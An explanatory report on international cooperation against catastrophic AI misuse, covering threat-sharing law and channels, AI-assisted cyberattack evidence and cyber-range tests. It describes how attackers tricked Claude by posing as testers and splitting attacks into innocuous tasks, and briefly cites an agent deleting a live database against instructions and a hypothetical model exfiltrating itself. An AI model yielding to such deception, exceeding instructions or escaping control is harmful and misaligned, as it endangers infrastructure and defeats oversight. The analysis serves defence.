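# How States Can Cooperate Against Catastrophic Misuse of AI: Threat Sharing, Cyber Defence and Deterrence

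## What is catastrophic misuse of AI, and why can no state handle it alone?

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass casualties or to disable services that very many people depend on, such as electricity, water, hospitals or payments. The two forms most discussed are attacks on computer networks and the use of AI to help make biological or chemical weapons. The AI in question is usually a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Such a model can write software, look for weaknesses in it and answer expert questions about pathogens, so it can help both a vaccine laboratory and someone who wants to hurt people. Because an attack of this kind can cross borders, governments have begun to discuss what information about such threats they should share and how they might deter the people behind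 them.

### Definition and boundaries

The definition depends on intent and scale. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a related legal term, "catastrophic risk", as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or evade the control of its developer or user.

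This definition is wider than catastrophic misuse in one respect, because it includes a model that escapes control even if nobody meant any harm. It is also narrower, because its cyberattack clause excludes hackers who closely supervise a model while it shuts down a power grid, which would count as catastrophic misuse.

Accidents differ from misuse because nobody intends the harm. In July 2025 an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little human help, deleted a company's live database on an online coding platform although the user had asked it to pause code changes. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) gives this as an example of risk entering business systems. Loss of control also involves no intent to harm, at least on the human side. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts,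 uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and classes these as malfunctions rather than malicious use. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) imagines one such case, in which a model copies itself out of its developer's computers.

Ordinary cybercrime is intentional but too small in scale to count as catastrophic misuse. For example, fraudsters have used synthetic speech to pose as technical support staff and trick people into paying fees or installing malicious software. A large financial loss is not enough to make a crime catastrophic misuse either. North Korean hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, several times the Californian damage figure, but a theft of any size is not in itself an attack on life or on a service that the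 public needs.

Real events can be hard to classify. In early November 2026, hackers tampered with refrigeration systems at dozens of European grocery stores in one night and spoiled the food. The attacks also affected French blood banks. Sabin (2026), in *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare*, reported no clear evidence that the attackers had used AI. That month the US Federal Aviation Administration also suffered an outage, which was a technical failure, not an attack. Mistaking one kind of event for another could be dangerous in relations between governments. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, warn that as AI systems grow more autonomous and opaque, governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. Accidents therefore matter even though they fall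 outside the definition, because one government may need to telephone another to explain that an apparent attack is a fault.

### The actors

States attack through their own intelligence and military services, and through proxies, which are groups that a government pays, directs or tolerates and whose acts it can deny. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), counted more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026. He believed that about 75% had links to states. The 75% figure is one government's judgement about one country and is hard to check from outside.

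Non-state actors are attackers who act without a government's orders. Criminal gangs mostly want money, and they often use ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A gang that locks a hospital's files may do as much harm as a saboteur. Terrorists may want mass harm for its own sake, and the fear is that AI will give them skills they have lacked. Xiao and colleagues describe a concern that small groups or even individuals could gain biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, also lists insiders and politically driven "hacktivists" as attackers.

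These categories describe motives and sponsors, which a victim cannot see. A former deputy director of the FBI's cyber division told Sabin it was hard to imagine that the refrigeration attacks were not the work of "a nation state pretending to be a criminal actor". Other observers suspected Iran rather than Russia.

The defenders each hold a different piece of the picture:

- AI companies can watch how customers use the models on their servers and can close an account. They lose both powers over an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, nobody can recall such a model after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily.
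- Software makers are usually the only ones able to repair their own products.
- A computer emergency response team (CERT) receives warnings of cyberattacks and passes them on for a country or a sector.
- Operators of power grids, hospitals and water systems run the machines under attack and have to install the repairs.

An AI company may see a customer asking suspicious questions without knowing whose network the customer is in. The victim sees an intruder but doesn't know which AI model, if any, the intruder is using. Mengesha observes that no single actor has authority or control across all these domains.

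### How a cyberattack proceeds

Some attacks begin with a stolen password or a deceived employee, but many begin with a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages that follow, and an invented case illustrates them.

Suppose a water company's engineers log in from home through a remote-access program. Attackers start with reconnaissance, scanning the internet for machines that run this program and noting the version. They then look for a vulnerability in it and write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw, for instance to let them in without a password. Once inside, they install software that lets them come back after a restart. They collect administrators' passwords and work their way from the office computers to the machines that run the pumps. Finally, they carry out their goal,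 which may be to copy data, lock files for ransom or stop the water.

Defenders can break this chain at any point before the end. A water company abroad that has already faced the same exploit could tell them what to look for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI can help attackers at several of the stages. When attackers work faster, there is less time for such a warning to arrive. AI hacking tools are "not magic," Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike told Sabin. Attackers who use them still need a flaw or some other way in.

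A patch is replacement code that a software maker issues to remove a flaw. It protects only the machines on which it is installed, and a hospital or utility may delay installing it because it has to test the patch or stop equipment first. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker does not yet know about or has had no time to fix, so no patch exists for it.

Defenders may have less than two days to fix a software flaw once someone publishes a proof of concept, which is code showing that the flaw can be exploited. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that 88% of the exploitation of such flaws it observed between January and June 2026 took place within 48 hours of the code's publication. The figure comes from a company that sells security products and excludes flaws without public attack code, so it does not describe cyberattacks in general. But for flaws of this kind, an organisation that installs patches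 once a month will usually be too late.

### Why the problem crosses borders

Organisations all over the world run the same software. In November 2026 attackers inserted malicious code into a product of the software provider Optimizely, affecting websites in dozens of countries. *Map shows countries hit by cyberattacks this month* (Trapnell, 2026) counted more than 40 countries with links to that month's publicly reported incidents. One expert Trapnell interviewed traced most of the map to two campaigns, each spread through a single type of supplier. That makes the number of attacks look less alarming, but it also means that dozens of governments had the same problem at the same time, and that the first to understand it had information useful to all the others.

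The people and machines behind an attack may be just as scattered. An attacker in one country can query a model that a company runs in another, send the attack through rented servers in a third and hit a hospital in a fourth. The hospital's government has the strongest reason to act, but it cannot arrest the attacker, seize the servers or order the AI company to hand over its records unless the other three governments help.

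A recent espionage campaign fits much of this description. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a group with links to China that combined an AI attack tool, Artex, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and another commercial model. According to Sabin, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in 14 countries in 11 days. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that investigators confirmed activity after a break-in at nine of them. For warning others, the number targeted matters more, because a targeted organisation could have used news from one that the group had already entered.

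One country's slowness thus puts other countries at risk. Attackers can use its unpatched machines to launch attacks elsewhere, and if its victims don't report what happened, later victims get no warning. Many countries seem poorly prepared to share such warnings. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based body, assessed 24 countries and found fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses in fewer than 30% of them. The assessment relied on public information up to August 2026, so it would miss confidential arrangements between intelligence services.

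A state can still reduce its risk on its own. It can require its utilities to install patches, keep spare equipment and rehearse for failures, and much of the damage attackers do today results from neglect that a government could correct without other states' help. But it cannot, alone, see an attack that has so far struck only other countries, or reach an attacker, server or company under another government's jurisdiction.

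### Why warnings are scarce

Warnings are less common than their value to others would suggest, because sending one can harm the sender. A company that reports a break-in admits a failure to its customers and shareholders, risks lawsuits and may give competitors useful knowledge. A government that warns another may reveal how it spies or which of its own systems are weak.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 countries run the same software, and that sending a warning loses the sender 3 units but saves every country, including the sender, 1 unit. The warning is worth 20 units to the group, but it leaves the sender 2 units worse off, so the sender keeps quiet. If all 20 countries agreed to send one warning each, every country would lose 3 and gain 20, a net gain of 17. But a country that broke the agreement while the others kept it would gain 19 and lose nothing. Economists call this free riding,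 and they call a good that encourages it in this way a public good.

According to *An Economic Analysis of the Private and Social Costs*, society can end up with too many locks and safes when everyone buys them without coordinating, whereas information that protects everybody tends to be in short supply, and its producers may need a collective organisation. Hansel, in *Cyber Security Governance and the Theory of Public Goods*, applies the theory to states and notes that the shortage worsens as the number of actors grows. Hansel gives two solutions. The first is for one state, or a small group, to carry the extra cost. In the example above, a country with enough exposed companies to save 4 units by its own warning would send it regardless of what the rest did. The second is for states to set up an international regime that identifies and punishes free riders.

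The theory fits warnings imperfectly, because the sender of a warning can choose who receives it, whereas nobody can keep a passer-by from benefiting from a street lamp. The sender can also drop a recipient that never sends anything back. That favours small groups of governments that exchange warnings with one another, and it leaves everybody outside those groups exposed.

Even a government with legal power over the victim of a cyberattack can wait days for information about it. When ransomware halted Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel carrier, 17 states declared emergencies. According to Lawfare, the company did not give the US administration technical information about the breach until five days after reporting it. US law has since moved towards compulsory reporting within three days. Such duties are rarer between countries. Mengesha points to the International Health Regulations as one model,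 under which states must report certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time.

With AI, states are also less certain what there is to warn about. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations, in which players pay into a common fund to avert a disaster. When they do not know the threshold for disaster, contributions collapse, even among players who would prefer to cooperate. People who study AI risk do not know its thresholds either, though governments can build relationships over decades and laboratory players cannot. *Information Sharing as a Critical Best Practice* is more hopeful, drawing on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work, in which people who voluntarily shared the cost of providing information learned from doing so that they could achieve other things together. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks information and incident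 sharing second in importance among its proposals and sixth in cost-effectiveness.

### Coordination, collaboration and the two tools

Governments can cooperate against these risks more or less closely. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) divides cooperation into coordination, which means agreeing on common goals and pursuing them independently and in parallel, and collaboration, which means pursuing them jointly. Its example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union affirmed shared aims for AI without undertaking any joint work. The British and American AI safety institutes collaborated when they tested a model together.

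Collaboration requires more trust than coordination. Two governments can coordinate by each ordering their power companies to patch a flaw within a week, without showing each other anything. If their analysts take apart the same malicious program together, they are collaborating, and each learns something about the other's skills and sources. Rivals will find coordination easier, but they have sometimes gone further when it suited them. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

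States can counter catastrophic misuse mainly by sharing information and deterring attackers. They can share threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their methods and their targets that helps others detect or stop them. They can also share news of dangerous flaws and urgent messages about incidents. Deterrence means persuading attackers not to try, either because the attack will probably fail or because punishment will follow. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, concludes that preventing AI-enabled cyberattacks requires international cooperation on both norms and enforcement.

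The tools depend on each other. An attack is more likely to fail if its target has heard about the previous one. Punishment requires attribution, which means establishing who was responsible, and the evidence for that may be held by an AI company in one country and a server owner in another. The tools can also conflict. A government that publishes its evidence to justify a punishment may show the attackers how it caught them.

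## What have attackers done with AI so far, and what could they do next?

How much effort governments should put into warnings and deterrence depends on what attackers can do with AI. The evidence comes from investigations of real attacks, controlled tests of models, and forecasts. Investigators learn of real attacks late and only in part, tests use networks that nobody is defending, and forecasts rest largely on judgement. All three show the same direction of change, but they differ on how much harm has followed.

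### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 the American AI company Anthropic noticed that someone was using its model, Claude, to break into computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group was targeting roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

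The group's operators chose the targets. They had built a program that split each intrusion into technical jobs small enough to look harmless on their own, and gave these to several copies of Claude. They also told the model that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Claude then mapped the networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People stepped in at a few points, for instance to approve the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, or to decide which data to copy out. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

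Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the pattern and volume of requests, which came several per second, faster than a person could type them. It confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems, and over the next ten days the company closed accounts, notified victims and worked with the authorities.

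Claude's mistakes slowed the attackers down. It often reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic called these mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders have little evidence to check this account against. Anthropic named no victims and published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as an internet address or a file's fingerprint, that other organisations could have searched for in their own systems. It also gave no grounds for blaming the Chinese state. The 80–90% figure measures effort rather than skill, so the remaining 10–20% may have mattered most if people chose the targets, built the program and made the difficult decisions.

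The group relied mainly on free, widely available security-testing tools. Anthropic concluded that if attackers need only a way to run existing tools together, many other groups could soon do the same. A sceptic could instead conclude that Claude merely automated what hackers already did, but events in 2026 have mostly supported Anthropic's view.

### Attacks in 2026

Threat reports from companies that run AI models are the most detailed source on how attackers use AI, because only these companies have the attackers' instructions to the models. But the reports are not representative. A company can see only its own customers, describes only the misuse it caught, and chooses which cases to publish. It also has an interest in looking vigilant, and perhaps in making its models look powerful. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude, so its view that attackers were probably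 misusing other companies' models in the same way was an inference.

Such reports also cannot measure the total amount of misuse. Malpedia, an online catalogue of threat research, lists one group label under the 2025 campaign and 37 under the misuse report Anthropic published in September 2026. The number could be higher because there were more attackers, because Anthropic searched more, or because the later report covered a wider subject.

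Victims and government agencies can see attacks that no AI company observes. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported in late November that Britain's NCSC had observed this rise since September. Organisations in several sectors had blamed incidents on "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a model operate hacking tools by itself. Security professionals designed these frameworks to test defences, but attackers combine them with cheap open-weight models or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. Artex attracted the most attention. Attackers used it in the espionage campaign that CrowdStrike described, and reportedly also to compromise the European Commission.

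The Artex espionage campaign targeted about seven times as many organisations as the 2025 campaign, but investigators confirmed only nine break-ins, compared with a handful in 2025. This suggests that the number of targets grew faster than the number of victims, though the comparison is weak because different investigators counted each campaign.

The NCSC added that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. On this evidence, AI has made ordinary hacking cheaper, faster and more persistent, but it has not yet produced a publicly known kind of attack that skilled people could not have carried out before.

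It is less clear whether attacks overall have become more common. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) noted that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, officials still had not seen a rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws being discovered, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). This may be consistent with the NCSC's later statement, because if gangs that used to work by hand have switched to AI, AI-assisted attacks will increase even if the total stays the same.

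### Tests on simulated networks

Tests remove some of this uncertainty because researchers know which model they are running and can repeat the attack. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated networks for models to attack, which it calls cyber ranges. In 2026 it published results for three ranges.

The Last Ones is a cyber range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploration to complete control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates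 an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never properly reached the industrial part. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version solved both ranges.

Zero Energy is much harder than earlier ranges, which contained a weak path for a model to find. Its designers left no deliberate way in and added stronger security controls, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed.

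| Published (2026) | Model | Range | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | none |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
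| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

With ten attempts each, the gap between three successes and six could easily be luck. The December result is unlikely to be luck, because a model with a true success rate of 75% would have about a 3% chance of succeeding in all 12 attempts.

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run overall took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, behaviour that was new in its cyber ranges.

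Several conditions made these networks easier to attack than a well-defended real one. The Last Ones had no defenders and no defensive software, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The simulated attacks also started inside the network, so the model did not have to find a way in. Zero Energy had better protection, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching it and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that make the public version refuse such work. The tests therefore measure whether a model can find a route through a network, but reveal much less about whether it could do so unnoticed. A 15-hour intrusion gives an alert security team a good deal of time to notice it, but many organisations have no such team, or none at night.

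*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, describes separate tests on real software and hardware that suggest the upper limit of AI's cyber capabilities in autumn 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, roughly two to four times the rates of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, "Elite".

OpenAI nevertheless rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, and AISI said its results support that rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. A model could meet either condition and still fail against the best-defended systems, so the failures at the Elite level don't refute the rating.

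AI models have improved at these tests faster than the testers expected. AISI measures their skill by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every eight months, which is almost threefold growth in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth in a year. That spring's models then exceeded the revised projection too.

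### What AI changes for an attacker

The clearest change is that attacks cost less. At the Zero Energy median of $168 per network, attacking 200 networks of that kind would cost about $34,000 in computing, which a modest criminal gang could afford. Real targets vary, and the gang would need a model without working safeguards. But before 2026, breaking into 200 protected networks took a large team of skilled people, which few organisations other than states could afford.

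AI also lets one person attack more targets at once. At the ratio in Anthropic's example, with six minutes of human review for every two and a half hours of machine work, one person could in theory supervise 25 intrusions at the same time. False results lower that number because a person has to check them. Attackers used to choose their victims carefully because each took so much effort, and small hospitals or local water companies were often not worth the trouble. These smaller targets are more exposed if an attempt takes almost no effort.

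There is less evidence that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs. Anthropic believes less experienced groups can "potentially" mount attacks on the scale of the 2025 campaign. The group behind that campaign was well resourced and professionally coordinated, and it had to build a complicated program first. Ready-made frameworks such as Artex have since made much of that work unnecessary, which is probably why the NCSC now sees them in several sectors.

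Defenders can use the same models, and Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyse the 2025 campaign. But Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that attacks will therefore probably grow. Attackers don't much care if an AI agent breaks something on somebody else's network, but a hospital has to be very careful about letting an agent change settings on its own machines. This disadvantage could shrink as agents become more reliable.

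### What still limits the harm

Attackers need a way in, but they can often find one because so many organisations leave old flaws unrepaired or passwords exposed. In the summer of 2026, models from four companies accidentally reached real systems during tests, and most got in by such basic means. Because attackers need a way in, ordinary precautions still stop many AI-assisted attacks, and a warning about a particular flaw is worth acting on.

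Safeguards are a second obstacle. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and a company may close the account before the tenth, as Anthropic did in 2025 after it noticed the activity. So a safeguard that sometimes fails can still help if someone is monitoring the account.

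Neither protection applies to open-weight models. These trail the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, which summarises an AISI study. In AISI's 2025 tests, the gap was six to ten months. If the current gap holds, open-weight models would match GPT-6.2 Astra at hacking between about March and June 2027, and anyone could download them. AISI warned, however, that its findings do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps closed models made in spring 2026.

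Attackers' intentions also limit the harm. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Spies generally want to stay hidden and criminals want money, so neither gains much from a national blackout. Terrorists who want mass harm don't have these reasons to hold back.

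### Forecasts and a risk model

Official forecasts have become more specific. In 2025 the NCSC judged that by 2027 AI would "almost certainly" make intrusions more effective and efficient, and so more frequent and intense. AI has since made them more effective and efficient, but in autumn 2026 it was still unclear whether they would become more frequent and intense as a result. That autumn Richard Horne, the agency's head, spoke of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months. The agency also expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, according to the headline of the NCSC's *Cyber chief*. RUSI reports that the NCSC thinks attackers will probably be using AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale.

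The main evidence behind these warnings is indirect. Large software makers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand in one month. These updates protect people who install them promptly, but attackers can also learn from them where to look for flaws in machines that haven't been updated. The same figures could therefore mean a safer year or a more dangerous one. The NCSC wants organisations to spend more on security, so it has some reason to stress the danger.

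Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to put numbers on the danger. They modelled nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs who send deceptive emails to elite intelligence services, and estimated yearly losses in dollars for each:

*expected loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*

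The model assumes that an attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Small improvements therefore compound quickly. For example, a hypothetical attacker with a 70% chance at each of five stages would succeed overall 17% of the time. If the chance at each stage rose to 80%, the overall chance would almost double to 33%.

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve hacking exercises of a given difficulty. Nine human experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. To cover all nine scenarios, they used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the models' answers for implausible values.

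With the best AI of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven scenarios, and rose most for deceptive emails sent by amateurs. They fell in two, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies, because the simulated experts thought AI tools would mislead these attackers or slow them down. Part of that fall seems to be a statistical artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which pulled down the average. The Anthropic case also gives reason to doubt the fall, since a capable state-sponsored group evidently found AI worth using.

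For the scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated ones, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, and such a large disagreement supports that advice. The reasoning behind the figures is more useful. In the scenario of an attack on large infrastructure, the simulated experts held that AI could not yet help much with sophisticated exploits, and that losses would climb once it could. In OpenAI's tests a year later, GPT-6 Astra found two zero-days by itself. The study's higher estimates, for a model that solves every exercise, may now be the better guide. However, these estimates are still average financial losses, which are a poor measure of a rare event that kills people.

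### How far this is from a catastrophe

As far as the public record shows, none of the AI-assisted attacks described above killed anybody or cut off a service that very many people depend on. The confirmed damage is mostly stolen information. To cause a catastrophe, an attacker would have to get from a company's office computers to the machines that run its pumps or turbines, defeat any safety devices and manual controls, and keep the service down for long enough, or in enough places, that people could not cope. The tests cover the first step and, in Cooling Tower, some of the second, but very little of the third. However, serious disruption has never required all of these skills. Ransomware stopped Colonial Pipeline's fuel deliveries years before any model could do this kind of work.

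The absence of a catastrophe should reassure us only a little, because so little time has passed. Suppose the models of April 2026 had raised the risk to an alarming average of one catastrophe every five years. The chance of seeing none in the eight months to December would still be about 88%. Someone who thought in April that this rate and a rate of zero were equally likely should still give the higher rate a 47% probability in December. Eight months without a catastrophe do count against more extreme predictions, such as that disaster would follow within weeks of a model learning to take over a network.

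Some preparation may also be hidden. Anthropic found signs that the 2025 group passed its access to other teams for longer-term use, and a state can use access it gained for spying to commit sabotage in a crisis. Victims cannot always tell when an attacker has used AI, and a state able to switch off another's power grid has good reasons to wait, including fear of retaliation.

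## How does a warning get from an AI company to another country's defenders?

An AI company may notice an attack before the victims do, but the people who could stop it may work at a utility on another continent. An invented case shows how a warning would have to reach them. One Monday morning, an American AI company's monitoring system flags six accounts that used its model over the weekend to look for ways into power utilities in Germany, Japan and a small country whose CERT has only a few staff. The times below are guesses at how long each step would take people working quickly.

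### The company investigates

The company can see the accounts' prompts, the exploit code the model wrote, the names of the utilities, the internet addresses the attackers connected from, and some payment details. It cannot see the utilities' networks, so it doesn't know whether anybody has broken in. Its analysts also have to rule out an innocent explanation, because hired security testers ask models for similar things. Anthropic spent ten days investigating the 2025 campaign. Suppose this company concludes after 24 hours that the activity is malicious and closes the accounts.

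The fastest way to warn utilities would be to telephone each one, and Anthropic did notify victims directly in 2025. But a utility may take a call from a stranger abroad about a break-in for a scam, and the company may not know who runs the control room, so it also warns its own government.

The main US law on such warnings, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, lets companies share information about cyber threats with the government and with one another (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2026). The Act shields them from antitrust claims and some other lawsuits, and exempts what they share from disclosure laws. In return, they must remove personal information that doesn't bear directly on the threat. A separate US law restricts what communications providers may tell the government about customers' messages without a legal order,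 except in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. How far that law covers chatbot prompts is less settled, so the company's lawyers will want to review the file before anything is shared. The company will probably share the addresses, the exploit and a short description, but withhold the payment details and most of the prompts.

The Act's definition of the bodies with which a company may share information excludes foreign governments. If the company sent the same file directly to Germany's national CERT, which is part of a German federal agency, the Act would not protect the company. American companies therefore have a legal reason to go through the US government, even when that is slower.

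### Washington passes it on

The natural recipient is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A playbook from CISA (2025) describes how companies can voluntarily share AI-related incidents and flaws with it, and what the agency does next. In this case its analysts take 18 hours to compare the file with other reports, ask the intelligence agencies whether they know the group, and decide whom to tell.

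If an intelligence agency contributes something secret, such as the group's links to a foreign government, somebody has to declassify it or remove it from the warning. At this stage, the warning usually loses the details of who the attackers are and what they want. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has described plans to make it easier to release the unclassified parts of indicators held on classified systems.

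CISA can send the technical details automatically using STIX, a standard format for describing threats, and TAXII, a standard way of moving those descriptions between computers. A STIX record might contain an internet address, the date from which the sender considers it malicious, an expiry date, and a link to a description of the attackers' method. The current version of STIX, from 2021, has no dedicated entry for a series of prompts to an AI model, so the sender has to put the prompts in free text or build an extension.

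CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing service works this way. A participant connects a server to its security equipment, which can then block an address without anyone reading the message. But in this case, checking the facts and getting permission take hours, and transmission adds almost nothing to the delay.

### Partner CERTs choose whom to tell

Staff at national CERTs know one another through FIRST, a worldwide association, and through regional networks in Europe and Asia, so CISA's staff can probably call someone they have met in Germany or Japan. Many CERTs also use MISP, free software for storing and exchanging threat information. Each organisation runs its own copy and decides how widely to share each entry. The software looks for matches between entries, so if the Japanese CERT had already recorded one of the addresses in an attack on a port, its analysts would see the connection at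 once.

Senders mark how widely a recipient may pass something on by using the Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST maintains:

- Red is for the individual recipients only.
- Amber allows recipients to tell people in their own organisation and its clients who need to know. A stricter version leaves out the clients.
- Green allows them to tell their professional community, but not the public.
- Clear places no limit on sharing.

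A cautious label can stop a warning from reaching the defenders who need it. If CISA marked this warning red, the German CERT would need CISA's permission before telling the utility. The labels are not legally binding, and a recipient who ignores one mainly risks getting no more warnings. EU privacy law is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. It treats many internet addresses as personal data but recognises network security as a legitimate reason to handle them.

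CISA has never dealt with the small country's CERT, so it uses the United Nations' directory of contact points, which opened in May 2024. Each participating state names a diplomatic and a technical contact, and by 2025 more than 100 states had done so. The UN sends test messages to check that the contacts answer. Joining is voluntary, and the contacts have no duty to act on a warning. In this case the technical contact is on leave, and the message goes unanswered for nearly two days.

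### The utilities act

Each utility receives a list of addresses, a description of the flaw and a few lines about the method. It doesn't get the prompts, which might have revealed what the attackers planned to do once inside. Its staff can block the addresses in minutes and search their records in hours, but repairing the flaw may mean shutting off remote access to equipment that engineers need.

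| Step | Germany | Small country |
|---|---|---|
| Company investigates | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| CISA checks and forwards | 18 hours | 18 hours |
| National CERT forwards | 6 hours | 48 hours |
| Utility searches its network | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Total | 52 hours | 114 hours |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median time to take over AISI's hardest simulated network was 15.4 hours, so both warnings might come too late for these utilities. The warnings could still help organisations the attackers had not yet reached. If the Artex espionage group had worked through its 200 or so targets at a steady pace over the 11 days, and somebody had noticed it at the start, a warning that took 52 hours would have come before the group reached about 160 of them, and one that took 114 hours would have come before it reached about 115.

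Suppose the German utility finds an intruder. EU rules require operators of essential services to send their authorities an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, and those authorities inform other affected member states where appropriate. No comparable rule requires anyone to report back to the AI company, which may never learn whether the attack worked.

### Which information ages fastest

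The warning in this case contains several kinds of information, which stay useful for very different periods. The periods below are rough judgements.

| Type | Example from the case | Useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators of compromise | Internet addresses, fingerprints of malicious files | Hours to weeks |
| Account and prompt patterns | Six accounts dividing one attack into harmless-looking requests | Days to months |
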